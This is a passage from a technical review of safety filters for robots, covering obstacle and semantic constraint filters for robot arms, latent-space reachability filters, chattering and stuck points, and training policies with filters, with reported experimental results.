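| Long | 16.5 | 59.8 | 54.3 | 46.3 |
| Average | 17.1 | 68.9 | 57.8 | 67.5 |

Avoiding collisions usually also helped with the task, because an arm that knocks something over can block its own view or path to the target. The exception was long tasks, where a detour sometimes left the arm in a position that was rare in the base policy's training data, and the policy could not resume the task.

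A collision did not end an episode or count against success, so in at least 40 percent of all episodes the unfiltered robot completed its task after hitting something. The share of episodes in which AEGIS succeeded without a collision can't be calculated exactly from its averages, but it must lie between 36 and 67 percent.

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper cannot hit the obstacle if the ellipsoids fully enclose both, but the arm still collided with something in almost a third of the episodes. They attribute this mainly to perception. The vision-language model sometimes named the wrong object, or the second network put it in the wrong place. The clean-up step discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre, so part of the object can stick out of its ellipsoid. The filter protects only the gripper, so the elbow or forearm could still hit things. A long object in the gripper could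 also hit something, because the gripper's ellipsoid doesn't grow to include it. The team also ran AEGIS on a real Franka arm, where it avoided obstacles that the unfiltered policy hit, but these results are in a video without success rates.

The filter's calculation takes about a third of a millisecond, but interpreting a scene takes much longer. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), monitors based on vision-language models run about one check per second, in which time a gripper moving at 20 centimetres per second travels 20 centimetres. Designers therefore tend to let a slow model choose the constraints and a fast filter enforce them. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026), a successor to AEGIS, uses the attention patterns inside the vision-language-action model to guide its filter.

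### Constraints that depend on what the arm is carrying

AEGIS keeps the gripper from hitting a laptop, but it would let the arm carry a full cup of water over one because nothing is in the way. The danger comes from the combination of the two objects. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to find such combinations and turn them into constraints that a barrier filter can enforce.

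The system first builds a 3D map of the scene from 50 to 200 depth images and labels every object in it. It then queries GPT-4o about each object in turn. For an arm holding a cup of water near a laptop, for example, it asks whether holding the cup above, beneath or around the laptop would be unsafe, whether the arm should be especially careful near the laptop, and whether the gripper may tilt while holding the cup. The system repeats each question about position several times and takes the majority answer.

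If "above the laptop" is unsafe, the software copies the laptop's 3D points, moves the copies up beyond the arm's reach, and fits a smooth block-like shape around both sets, creating a forbidden column of space over the laptop. Where the language model's output calls for caution, the filter sets a stricter limit on how fast its barrier function h may fall. In one demonstration the normal limit was h² and the cautious limit was h²/4, so the hand could approach only a quarter as fast. A dry sponge triggers none of these constraints, so the arm may carry it over the laptop.

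On a test set of more than 50 constraints, the language model found 99 percent of those that people had listed. Only 60 percent of the constraints it proposed were on the list, so it was far more likely to restrict the arm unnecessarily than to miss a danger. When asked for all the constraints in one prompt, it found only 78 percent of the listed ones, and only 29 percent of its proposals were on the list. The team tuned its prompts for accuracy on this same data, so performance on new objects may be lower.

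A person then steered a real Franka arm along 40 trajectories with each version of the system. With a cup of water near a laptop and books, the arm broke a constraint during 59 percent of the time steps without a filter, and during 42 percent with a filter that only prevented collisions. With the full filter, it broke no constraints in this scene or any other they tested. This is good evidence that the filter enforces its constraints, but not that the constraints are complete, because the team counted violations only of constraints the system had generated. If the language model overlooks a hazard, or the map puts the laptop in the wrong place, the count won't reveal the mistake.

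The rule against tilting is also weaker than the others. Brunke and colleagues turned this rule into a penalty to make sure that the quadratic program has a solution. The penalty lowered the hand's typical rotation speed by 75 percent, but it does not guarantee that the cup stays upright.

In a small user study of moving bottles, operators completed 132 transfers an hour with the filter and 120 without it, and the share of time in violation fell from 5 percent to zero. In a kitchen, the filter also stopped learned policies from putting a metal cup in a microwave and a spray can on a stove. Completing either task was itself hazardous, so the filter had to make the policy fail.

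Brunke and colleagues assume that nothing in the scene moves except the object in the gripper. If someone slides the laptop across the table after the robot has made its map, the forbidden column stays at the laptop's old position.

### A safety value learned from images

Some failures can't be usefully described in terms of position. Whether candy falls out of an open bag depends on how the bag folds, how full it is and how quickly the arm pulls. But people can easily recognize a spill in a picture. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) introduces a latent safety filter that starts from labelled pictures. Like SkyDreamer, the filter uses a world model, and it calculates a reachability value inside that model's predictions.

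An encoder turns the camera images and joint readings into a list of numbers z, the latent state. For the candy experiment, the encoder was a vision network that had already learned from a large collection of images. It divided each image into 256 patches and described each with 384 numbers. A transition model then learns from recordings to predict how the latent state changes:

next z = prediction from (z, action a)

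The next component is a failure classifier, ℓ(z). People label recorded images as safe or failed, and the classifier learns to output a positive number for safe ones and a negative number for failures. It takes the place of the hand-written margin in ordinary reachability, but it recognizes a failure only once it has happened. Preventing one requires the safety value:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(next z) }

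Suppose the arm has just pushed a stack of blocks too hard. The blocks are still standing, so ℓ is +1. If every available action leads to a fallen stack with ℓ = −1, V is already −1. In one simulated example, the classifier detected the failure at step 28, when the blocks had fallen, but V was negative from step 14, when they began to tip.

Reinforcement learning trains one network to estimate V and a second to choose the action that keeps V highest. Both learn entirely from the world model's predictions, so the robot doesn't need to spill anything more at this stage. At run time, the filter predicts the latent state that the policy's proposed action would lead to, and switches to the second network's action if V in that state is not above a threshold. The threshold is 0.3 on the real robot, which leaves some room for errors and delay.

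Nakamura and colleagues first tested the filter in simulation, where an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. The task policy had learned with a penalty for toppling them, but without the filter it still toppled them in 18 of 50 runs. With the filter, it toppled them in 10, and its success rate rose from 64 to 80 percent. In a sample this small, chance could account for some of the difference. A rival filter that estimated the probability of a failure was very sensitive to its threshold. With that filter, the arm toppled blocks in 28 percent of runs at a threshold of 0.1. At 0.05, it toppled them in 22 percent and left 70 percent of the tasks unfinished.

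In a hardware test, a Franka arm had to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The world model learned from 1,000 recordings of random movements, 150 of careful lifts and 150 of spills. The team trained a bad policy by demonstrating lifts from the closed end of a bag, with a hidden seal keeping the candy in. With an unsealed bag, this policy spilled candy in 11 of 15 attempts without the filter and in 4 with it. Three of those 4 spills were a single Skittle. The filter did not interfere with a good policy, which dropped one Skittle in total with the filter and one without it. The team did not report how often the bad policy finished lifting the bag when the filter was on.

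The filter still worked with Skittles bags in other colours and with a black cloth on the table. It failed with bags of M&M's, which are stiffer. The encoder's earlier training probably let it handle changes in appearance, but the transition model had learned only how a Skittles bag moves.

Later work removes some of the design's limits. The original filter needs retraining for each new kind of failure, whereas *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user specify the failure at run time with an image. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) uses the learned value as a barrier function, so the filter corrects actions smoothly instead of switching abruptly to the safety network. These filters still lack the guarantees of exact reachability, because the world model, the classifier and the value can all be wrong. The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) calls such filters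 indispensable for tasks like these, but classes them as empirical safeguards.

### When the latent state leaves out the hazard

A latent filter can react only to what the encoder keeps. Encoders often learn to make the next latent state easy to predict, which they can do by leaving out information. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) shows how serious this problem can be, using a ball in a simulated maze instead of an arm. A block appeared at random places in the maze, visible in the camera images but with no effect on the readings of the ball's position and speed.

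The team made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block was, so that the same action was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. In every pair, the world model's encoder gave the two scenes almost identical latent states, and a filter that used those states could not tell the scenes apart.

Mootz and colleagues set the filter's threshold to accept about 2 percent of dangerous actions. It accepted 1.8 percent overall, but 15.3 percent of those that were dangerous because of the block. It kept the overall rate low by rejecting other actions, including many safe ones, and the ball reached its goal in only 39 percent of episodes, compared with 72 percent without a filter. Adding safety labels to the world model's training did not help, but using a separate small encoder trained only on safety labels did. With that encoder, the ball reached its goal in 72 percent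 of episodes, and hits on the block fell from 11 percent to 1 percent.

Even with a good encoder, the world model's predictions can be wrong. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, measure the world model's uncertainty and treat states where it is very high as hazards. But a model can be wrong without being uncertain. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, simulated a car that moved 50 percent faster on a slippery patch absent from the training data. An uncertainty score based on disagreement between several predictors stayed low there, and the car hit an obstacle.

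Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with the next camera image:

error = ‖observed z − predicted z‖

The filter then uses the lowest value of V among all latent states within a certain distance of the new prediction. That distance grows when recent errors have been large, so the filter became more cautious once the car reached the slippery patch and steered it away in time. This method wouldn't help in the maze, because if the encoder leaves out the block, the block is missing from both the predicted and the observed state, and the error stays small.

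Uncertainty can also come from the objects. An egg may slide off a spatula or stick to it, depending on how much oil there is. Nakamura and colleagues' filter averages over the outcomes its world model predicts. If four outcomes in five have a value of +1 and the fifth has −1, the average is +0.6 and the filter allows the action. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) presents LUCID, a filter that instead trains an opponent to search for the worst outcome. The opponent must stay close to the world model's predictions and avoid states unlike the training data. Recordings held back from training determine these limits.

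In simulation, an arm had to tilt one block so that a second block slid off it onto a third. The table gives success and failure rates in percent for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The remaining runs neither succeeded nor failed.

| Filter | Success, varied physics | Failure, varied physics | Success, fixed physics | Failure, fixed physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 54 | 43 | 56 |
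| Ordinary latent filter | 45 | 54 | 60 | 39 |
| LUCID without the check for unfamiliar states | 0 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| LUCID | 73 | 19 | 81 | 18 |

When the sliding block's mass, friction and bounce varied, the ordinary filter made almost no difference. In the third row, the opponent can choose any imagined outcome, so every action seems to risk disaster and the arm never finishes its task.

LUCID's caution can also keep the robot from finishing a task. Seo and Bajcsy replayed each of 100 recordings of successful human control under 20 different physical settings. LUCID reduced failures from 47 to 11 percent, but successes rose only from 33 to 34 percent because most of the prevented failures became unfinished tasks. On a real Franka arm serving fried eggs from spatulas with different surfaces, it cut the failure rate from 44 to 13 percent. Like every latent filter, it cannot predict outcomes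 that its world model has not learned to represent.

### Training safety into the model

Developers can also train the vision-language-action model itself to act safely. SafeVLA, from 2025, does this with constrained reinforcement learning. The robot then needs no obstacle map and no extra computation while it works. But Hu and colleagues point out that retraining a large model is expensive and that nothing checks its commands afterwards. They did not compare AEGIS with SafeVLA directly.

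Two newer training methods use ideas from filters, though they still influence only what the model tends to do. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses a video world model to predict the safety cost of an action during training. *ShieldVLA* (2026) argues that penalties on the expected cost leave some violations in place or make the robot too cautious. It trains a reachability value from images, using safety scores from a vision-language model as labels. Training then rewards only task progress where that value indicates that the robot is safe, and only recovery near unsafe states. Across five benchmarks, this reduced the safety cost by 57 percent on average compared with SafeVLA and raised the success rate by 13 percentage points.

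Muraccioli and colleagues showed how much a filter can add to safety training, though they tested a walking Unitree H1 humanoid rather than an arm. The robot's policy had learned with a method that randomly ends training runs when the robot breaks a constraint. On the real robot, the policy still broke limits 10 times a second, and nearly all of these violations were of torque limits, which its training had covered. The filter, Acc-CBF-QP, reduced the total to 0.8 violations a second. All the remaining violations were of speed limits, which the training had not covered. The filter reduced these only slightly, from 1.05 to 0.8 a second. In simulation, where the filter's model of the robot was accurate, it eliminated all violations. The manufacturer's model of the real H1 had a mass error of more than 8 kilograms, which the team could only partly correct.

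Capping the torque alone would have prevented most of the violations on the real robot. But in a simulated test of fast walking, capping the torque did not stop the robot from exceeding its joint limits or hitting itself. Acc-CBF-QP prevented both, though every filtered run still ended in a fall, typically after about three seconds.

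## What happens when a policy and a filter control the same machine?

A policy trained without a filter learns how the machine responds to the policy's own commands. A command u in state x leads to the next state f(x, u). Once engineers add a filter, the machine receives the filter's corrected command φ(x, u) instead, and the next state becomes f(x, φ(x, u)). These two next states are the same far from any limit but differ near one, where the policy is controlling a system with dynamics it wasn't trained on.

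The policy may keep proposing a command that the filter has just rejected, because nothing in its training discouraged it. The filter may also bring the machine into states that were rare in training. For example, detours made by AEGIS, the obstacle filter for robot arms, sometimes left an arm where its policy could not resume the task. In both cases, the filter can keep every constraint satisfied while the machine shakes, stops or fails at its task.

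### Chattering

Suppose a policy moves a robot hand towards a limit at half a metre per second, and a simple filter checks its commands ten times a second. When the next step would cross the limit, the filter moves the hand back at the same speed. One step later the hand is 5 centimetres further from the limit, so the filter allows the policy's next command. The hand moves back and forth five times a second for as long as the policy keeps commanding it towards the limit.

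A barrier filter with an exact model would slow the hand gradually and hold it at the limit. On real machines, barrier, reachability and predictive filters can all chatter. In *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023) attribute chattering in predictive filters to the fact that an ordinary one minimizes only its current correction. It lets the machine approach a limit at speed, because nothing needs correcting yet, and then has to correct hard. The hard correction moves the machine away from the limit, and the cycle repeats.

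Chattering can also undermine the safety guarantee. The filter's proof relies on a bound on the model's errors, which engineers usually measure during smooth motion. Rapid reversals near a limit can produce errors that exceed that bound.

To fix this, the team keeps the corrections small over several future steps. The filter simulates the policy on its model of the machine to predict the policy's next commands, then chooses a plan that stays close to all of them, weighting each step 15 percent less than the one before. If the policy is about to push against a limit repeatedly, the filter corrects earlier and more gently.

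The test used a Crazyflie drone, which had to fly back and forth along a line. The reference path swung 1.5 metres to each side, but the filter had to keep the drone within 0.75 metres of the centre and below half a metre per second, so the controller constantly pushed the drone against both limits. The controller was a linear quadratic regulator, which is a conventional feedback rule rather than a learned policy. The table gives averages over five flights with each filter.

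| Filter | Command variation (m/s) | Largest correction (m) | Steps corrected, out of 497 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 | – | – |
| One step | 30.3 | 0.46 | 76 |
| One step, with a penalty on changing commands | 15.9 | 0.44 | 299 |
| Two steps | 23.2 | 0.45 | 81 |
| Five steps | 13.7 | 0.42 | 175 |
| Ten steps | 6.2 | 0.30 | 194 |

Command variation measures how fast the commands change over the whole flight, so jerky flying raises it. The ordinary filter multiplied it by almost 12. The ten-step filter reduced the drone's peak-to-peak oscillation near the limits from 16.3 to 3.6 centimetres, but the commands still varied more than twice as much as without a filter.

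The penalty in the third row, which other researchers had used for miniature race cars, also reduces chattering. But it smooths every command, so unlike the multi-step filter, it would slow down a policy that makes fast, harmless movements far from any limit.

The team tested learned controllers only in simulation. They filtered two reinforcement learning policies and a linear controller on a cart balancing a pole, and a filter that looked further ahead reduced command variation by up to 73 percent. The ordinary filter chattered even though its model was almost exact, so a better model would not have solved the problem. Looking ten steps ahead took about 60 percent more computing time. Looking ahead also requires the filter to simulate the controller, which it can do for a neural network but not for a human pilot.

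### Stuck points and limit cycles

A filter can also stop a machine permanently. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) studies controllers that would reach their goal from any starting point if nothing were in the way. With a barrier filter added, the same controllers can come to rest away from the goal.

The reason is easiest to see in a robot that moves at exactly the velocity it receives. When a barrier filter intervenes, it adds a push in the direction of ∇h, straight away from the limit:

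u_filtered = u_proposed + c·∇h, with c > 0

The robot stops when the filter's correction cancels the policy's command, which requires the command to point straight at the limit. The filter corrects only as far as h′ = −α·h, and a robot at rest has h′ = 0, so h must also be zero and the stuck points lie on the edge of the safe set. This holds whether the policy is a neural network or a simple formula.

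Some stuck points trap the robot and others do not. Suppose a round obstacle with a radius of 1 metre has its centre 2 metres from the goal, and the robot has reached the far side, 3 metres from the goal. The policy's speed towards the goal is k₁ times the remaining distance, and its speed back to the centre line is k₂ times the sideways offset s. On the centre line itself the robot is stuck. Slightly to one side, it slides along the obstacle's edge at a speed of about

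(3·k₁ − k₂)·s

where a positive value means away from the stuck point. With both constants equal to 1, a robot 10 centimetres off the line slides outwards at 20 centimetres per second and gets round the obstacle. With k₂ = 4, it slides back at 10 centimetres per second and stays stuck. A policy that corrects sideways errors strongly, which is normally a virtue, can therefore turn an obstacle into a trap.

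For a linear controller and a single round obstacle, no tuning removes the stuck point. Some starting points lead past the obstacle on the left and others on the right, so at least one between them must lead past on neither side. Tuning can at best leave a single stuck point that repels the robot, and on a real machine a little noise is enough to push the robot off it. The fourth-order barrier filter for quadrotors probably created stuck points that attract the drone, since 39 of its 300 simulated flights ended with the drone permanently stopped at the edge of an obstacle.

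Chen and colleagues remove the traps by tuning the controller and the filter together. Their algorithm simulates many runs with the filter on, measures how far the robot stays from the goal in each, and adjusts the controller's gains, the constant α and the filter's measure of which command counts as "nearest". Each update must keep the controller able to reach the goal without the filter. In a scene with five elliptical obstacles, there were three stuck points that attracted the robot and one that repelled it before tuning. Afterward, all the remaining stuck points repelled it, and every simulated run reached the goal. The tests used a point moving in a plane under a linear controller, which is a much simpler system than a quadrotor controlled by a neural network.

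Filters can also produce limit cycles, in which the machine repeats the same loop forever. The combined equations of the controller and filter can cause this even without delays or abrupt corrections, when the filter acts continuously on an exact model. Chen and colleagues cite earlier mathematical work for this, but their own simulations show only points where the machine gets stuck.

### Training with the filter in place

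If the trouble comes from a mismatch between training and use, one remedy is to train the policy with the filter in place. In an early version from 2018, Gal Dalal and colleagues added a layer that replaced an unsafe action with the closest one that would respect the constraints at the next time step. Looking one step ahead is not enough for a machine with momentum. In the corridor, the drone needs 10 metres to stop from 10 metres per second, but such a layer, checking ten times a second, would let it hold that speed until it was less than 2 metres from the wall.

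The most detailed drone experiments are in *Safety Filtering While Training*, whose journal version appeared in January 2025. There Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues combine a predictive filter, which checks for a complete safe plan, with three changes to training:

- The filter corrects every command during training, so the policy practises on the machine that it will later control.
- The policy loses reward in proportion to the square of each correction, α·‖u_proposed − u_filtered‖². Here α is the weight of the penalty and has nothing to do with the constant in a barrier filter.
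- Each run starts in a state from which the filter can find a safe plan. The program draws random states and discards any that fail this test.

They trained policies with PPO in simulation to fly a Crazyflie around a three-dimensional figure eight in five seconds by setting the thrust of each rotor. The reward at each step was exp(−2·distance²), which is 1 on the path, 0.98 at 10 centimetres from it and 0.14 at a metre. A perfect flight would score 250. The path went slightly outside the position limits, so no policy could follow it exactly and stay within them. They trained the baselines without any of the three changes, and some baselines lost a fixed amount of reward for every step that broke a constraint.

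| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Command variation with filter | Training steps that broke constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 | 82.8% |
| Violation penalty 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 | 67.0% |
| Violation penalty 1 | 199.1 | 206.8 | 3.2 | 74.5% |
| All three changes, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 | 0.23% |
| All three changes, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 | 0.22% |
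| All three changes, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 | 0.22% |
| All three changes, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 | 0.22% |

In the first row, the plain policy, which was trained without the filter, lost 22 points when the team switched the filter on. Part of that loss was unavoidable because the path crosses limits that the filter enforces. But policies trained with the filter scored up to 214.1 under the same limits, so more than half of the loss probably came from the mismatch between the plain policy and the filter.

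The clearest benefit is the drop in constraint violations, shown in the last column. With all three changes, 0.22 percent of training steps broke a constraint, compared with 82.8 percent for the plain baseline. The team attributes the remaining violations to a relaxation of the filter's constraints. The gains in return are much less certain, because the best filtered policy beat the best baseline by 2 percent, while scores varied by about 14 points either way between training runs and starting states.

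Filtered training also passed a return of 200 in 2.5 times fewer steps than the plain baseline, but each step took about five times as long because the filter had to solve its planning problem. In a fast simulator, filtered training would therefore take about twice the computing time to reach that score. The extra computing time is worthwhile when experience is hard to collect, especially on a real machine.

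Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues then trained new policies for a real Crazyflie in a simulator that included the drone's software. These policies output only the desired tilt, and an onboard controller handled the rest. Each policy flew a flat figure eight five times with the filter on. The maximum possible return was 375.

| Training | Return | Command variation | Training steps that broke constraints |
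|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 263.5 | 237.3 | 47.7% |
| Violation penalty 1 | 311.7 | 143.8 | 14.3% |
| All three changes, α = 0.1 | 314.2 | 234.8 | 11.9% |
| All three changes, α = 1 | 316.1 | 199.9 | 6.3% |
| All three changes, α = 10 | 305.5 | 154.0 | 2.7% |

Compared with the plain baseline, filtered training raised the return by up to 20 percent in the policy with α = 1 and cut command variation by up to 35 percent in the policy with α = 10.

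The advantage almost disappears against the baseline with a violation penalty. The policy with α = 1 scored less than 1.5 percent higher, and its commands varied 39 percent more. The smoothest filtered policy had 7 percent more command variation than that baseline and a slightly lower return. On this task, an ordinary penalty, which needs no filter in training, gave nearly all the improvement. The team suggests that the flat path was easier than the simulated one. The penalty requires a simulator where breaking constraints is harmless, whereas filtered training could in principle take place on the drone.

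### Which command should the learner record?

When the filter changes a command during training, the learning algorithm can use either the command the policy proposed or the one the machine carried out. Published advice conflicts. *Safety Filtering While Training* records the proposed command for PPO and similar algorithms, which learn only from their current policy's behaviour. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general guide to the field, recommends training the critic on the executed command, because otherwise it credits outcomes to actions that never took place.

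Whether to record the policy's proposed action or the filtered command depends on the learning algorithm. PPO needs the proposal, because the probability ratio that limits its updates makes sense only for actions the policy drew. Suppose the policy's proposals are spread around 5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, it draws 5.2, and the filter sends 1. If an update moves the average to 4.9, the probability of proposing 5.2 falls by about 10 percent, within PPO's usual limit of 20 percent. The probability of proposing 1 is tiny before and after the update, but it rises almost fivefold, so recording the filtered command would make a small update appear drastic.

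Other algorithms, such as the one used in HIL-SERL, train a critic Q(s, a) that takes the action as an input and can learn from actions from any source. They can learn from the filtered command as they would from an expert demonstration. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that stores both the policy's command and the filtered one, trains the critic on the filtered one, and penalizes the policy for unsafe proposals.

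*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) formally compares two ways to train a policy with a safety filter. The first treats the filter as part of the environment and records the actions the policy proposes. The second treats it as the last layer of the policy and records the filtered commands. The best achievable return is the same either way. The paper proves that the individual updates are also identical for algorithms that sample their actions and use a critic that estimates value from the state alone. PPO has that kind of critic, but the proof doesn't cover it because PPO limits its updates.

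Both approaches suffer from what Markgraf and colleagues call action aliasing. Suppose the corridor drone is so close to the wall that the filter makes it brake at 3.1 metres per second squared or harder. Whether the policy proposes to hold its speed, accelerate gently or accelerate as hard as it can, the filter sends the same braking command. The next state and the reward are also the same, so the algorithm cannot learn that one proposal was less dangerous than another.

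With the filter in the environment, an accurate critic gives the same value to every unsafe proposal that the filter maps to the same command, so it offers the policy no direction for improvement among them. With the filter inside the policy, the algorithm has to differentiate through the filter's correction. Moving an unsafe proposal straight towards or away from the limit does not change the filtered command, so the derivative in that direction is zero. Each further active constraint can remove another direction. The problem is milder in practice when the filter is in the environment, because a real critic always has errors that leave some gradient to follow.

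The simulation results match this analysis. Markgraf and colleagues used four tasks, including balancing a quadrotor and steering among obstacles, with seven training runs for each method. For TD3, an algorithm whose policy always outputs the same action in a given state, putting the filter in the environment usually worked better than putting it in the policy, where several runs never converged.

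Penalizing the size of the correction restores the missing information, because a wild proposal now receives a larger penalty than a mild one. With this penalty, or with a second critic that predicts future corrections, the version with the filter inside the policy matched the other version and sometimes outperformed it, but took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. The penalty has to suit the task. On a pendulum, a large penalty made TD3 much worse. When the best route ran close to obstacles, penalties slightly lowered the return of an algorithm that samples its actions, because they discouraged the policy from approaching the limit.

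For most robot policies trained with PPO, the practical choice is therefore to record proposals and penalize corrections, as in the Crazyflie study. Aliasing also explains why, in that study's simulations, the return of the policy with α = 1 fell from 214.1 to 31.2 when the team removed the filter. With a small penalty, the policy could make unsafe proposals and lose little reward as long as the filter corrected them.

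### Removing the filter after training

At α = 10 the average return in simulation was the same with and without the filter, but a good return shows only that the drone stayed near its path. All of the policies broke constraints in simulation without the filter, including those with the largest penalties. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore warn against concluding from the return that a policy has learned to be safe and no longer needs supervision.

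Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, take the opposite position. They train with a filter so that the robot can do without one afterwards. A barrier filter corrects each command in simulation, and the policy also receives a safety reward:

safety reward = min(∇h·v + α·h, 0) + exp(−‖v − v_filtered‖² / σ²) − 1

v is the policy's proposed velocity, α is again the barrier filter's constant, and σ sets how quickly the penalty grows. The first term is negative when the proposed velocity breaks the barrier condition, and the rest falls from 0 towards −1 as the correction gets larger. The correction has a simple formula, so 4,096 simulated robots can train at once with little slowdown.

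The team first tested the method on a simulated point that had to reach a goal among obstacles. The table shows success rates in percent over 1,000 random scenes.

| Training | Filter on in use | Filter off in use |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0 | 92.7 |
| Safety reward only | not reported | 91.9 |
| Filter only | 98.8 | 38.7 |
| Neither | not reported | 51.4 |

A policy trained with a filter alone succeeded less often after the filter was removed than a policy that had never had one, which is strong evidence that it had come to depend on the filter. The safety reward prevented most of this drop. Adding the filter to the safety reward raised the success rate by less than one point. The gain was larger with random disturbances in the motion, where the success rate was 91.7 percent with the filter and 87.6 percent without it.

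Yang and colleagues then ran policies on a real Unitree G1 humanoid without a filter. The robot steered around obstacles even when its operator commanded it to walk into them. It also climbed 30-centimetre steps, on which it caught its feet when running a policy trained without the method. They don't report the number of trials, so these results show that the approach can work but not how reliably.

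They give practical reasons for leaving the filter out. A humanoid has little computing power to spare and only a noisy estimate of its own state, and a policy trained on noisy observations can learn to allow for the noise. On stairs, for example, the barrier function in simulation measured the distance from the swinging foot to the next step. The real robot had no sensor pointed at the stairs and climbed by feel, so a filter running on it would not have had that distance.

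The argument is weaker for the obstacles, because the robot already located them with a camera and engineers could have run the same simple formula on the robot. In the navigation test, removing the filter raised the best policy's failure rate from 1.0 to 7.3 percent. These figures favour keeping the filter when the necessary measurements exist and a failure could hurt someone. Without those measurements, training the policy against a filter in simulation is still better than ignoring the constraint, but the only evidence that the policy is safe is then its test record, which is not a guarantee.

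### When filtering need not cost performance

One reason to want the filter gone is the belief that it holds the machine back. As Oh and colleagues proved, a perfect filter need not do so. Their theorem compares the best policy among those that never fail with the best policy in a filtered world, where every proposal passes through such a filter before it takes effect. For every state x in the largest possible safe set,

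best return in the filtered world = best return of any policy that never fails

The equality holds because a policy that never fails proposes only safe actions, which a perfect filter doesn't change. The policy earns the same return in the filtered world, so the left side cannot be smaller than the right. Nor can it be larger, because any policy combined with the filter is itself a controller that never fails. A policy whose return in the filtered world is within some small ε of the best is therefore also within ε of the best safe policy, provided it runs with the same filter.

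The theorem applies to policies that learn with the filter in place, so it is consistent with the Crazyflie policies performing worse when the team added a filter after training.

The theorem requires training to start inside the largest safe set, a condition that the Crazyflie study approximates with safe resets. It also requires the physics, rewards and filter to stay constant, but a drone's physics change as its battery runs down. The same filter must run in training and in use, so the theorem does not support removing it after training. The algorithm must also come close to the best filtered policy. The theorem preserves any convergence proof the algorithm already has, but reinforcement learning with large neural networks generally has none, and action aliasing makes the search for that policy harder.

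Most real filters are not perfect in the theorem's sense. The barrier filter in the worked example at first braked harder than necessary, and the predictive filter in the corridor capped the drone's cruising speed because its plan was short. Any margin for model error also makes a filter more restrictive. The ten-step filter that reduced the Crazyflie's oscillation is further from perfect than the one that caused it, because it intervenes early, correcting commands that are still safe. The theorem concerns only reward, so a perfect filter may still chatter unless the reward penalizes jerky motion.

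A filter that forbids some safe commands may block one that the best safe policy needs, so the theorem no longer rules out a loss of performance. The policy can also fail if the filter permits some unsafe commands. Oh and colleagues saw this in their simulations of a wheeled robot, where a filter based on a learned safety value still let some violations through.

Their other filter, which always kept a safe stop available, was also imperfect because it rejected any command after which the robot could not stop within a fixed time. Policies trained with this filter scored about as well as those trained without one when the robot had to reach a goal. They learned faster and scored higher when the robot had to circle quickly near a wall, probably because the filter prevented training runs that would have ended in a crash. An imperfect filter can therefore be used without lowering performance,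 at least on a robot that can always stop, but the theorem does not establish how much performance would drop on one that cannot.

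## When does the safety filter itself fail on real hardware?

Chattering and stuck points can occur even while the filter keeps the machine within its limits. On real hardware, the filter can also let the machine exceed those limits, because commands arrive late and the safety guarantee's assumptions about the motors, the model and the state estimate hold only approximately. Engineers usually compensate with a larger margin, which slows the machine down or keeps it from finishing some tasks.

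### Too little braking power

Suppose a quadrotor is 3 metres from an obstacle and closing at 4 metres per second, with no room to swerve or climb. Its software limits the tilt to 0.25 radians, about 14 degrees, as Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues did in their real Crazyflie flights. At that tilt, a drone that holds its height can brake at

9.81 × tan(0.25) ≈ 2.5 metres per second squared

Stopping from 4 metres per second takes 4²/(2 × 2.5) = 3.2 metres, so the drone hits the obstacle at about 1 metre per second even under full braking. To prevent the collision, a filter would have had to start braking at least 3.2 metres from the obstacle, or 4.2 metres to stop 1 metre short of it.

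In the earlier example, the drone approached at 2 metres per second. With the same barrier function and settings, the barrier condition now requires braking at 5.3 metres per second squared. The tilt limit allows less than half of that, so the quadratic program has no solution.

The software still has to send some command when the safety filter fails. Rahmadiansah's November 2026 simulations show how badly that command can perform. The reference path led through three obstacles at no more than about 1 metre per second, and the acceleration limit varied between runs. Negative clearance means the drone came closer to an obstacle than the required distance.

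| Acceleration limit (m/s²) | Steps without a solution | Smallest clearance (m) | Tracking error (m, root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 352 | −1.415 | 0.397 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.826 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.786 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.748 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.747 |

At the lowest acceleration limit, the filter's optimization program had no solution for about 16 percent of the flight. In those steps the software sent the tracking controller's own command, capped at that limit, which steered the drone into the obstacles. The drone passed within 30 centimetres of an obstacle's centre, almost as close as with no filter. This run also had the smallest tracking error in the table, because the drone stayed near the reference path when it should have left it to avoid the obstacles.

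The usual remedies are to consider obstacles earlier, fly more slowly or use stronger motors. A more systematic one is to build the braking limit into the barrier function, as in the corridor example:

h = d − v²/5 − 1

At a distance d of 3 metres, this function limits the closing speed v to 3.2 metres per second.

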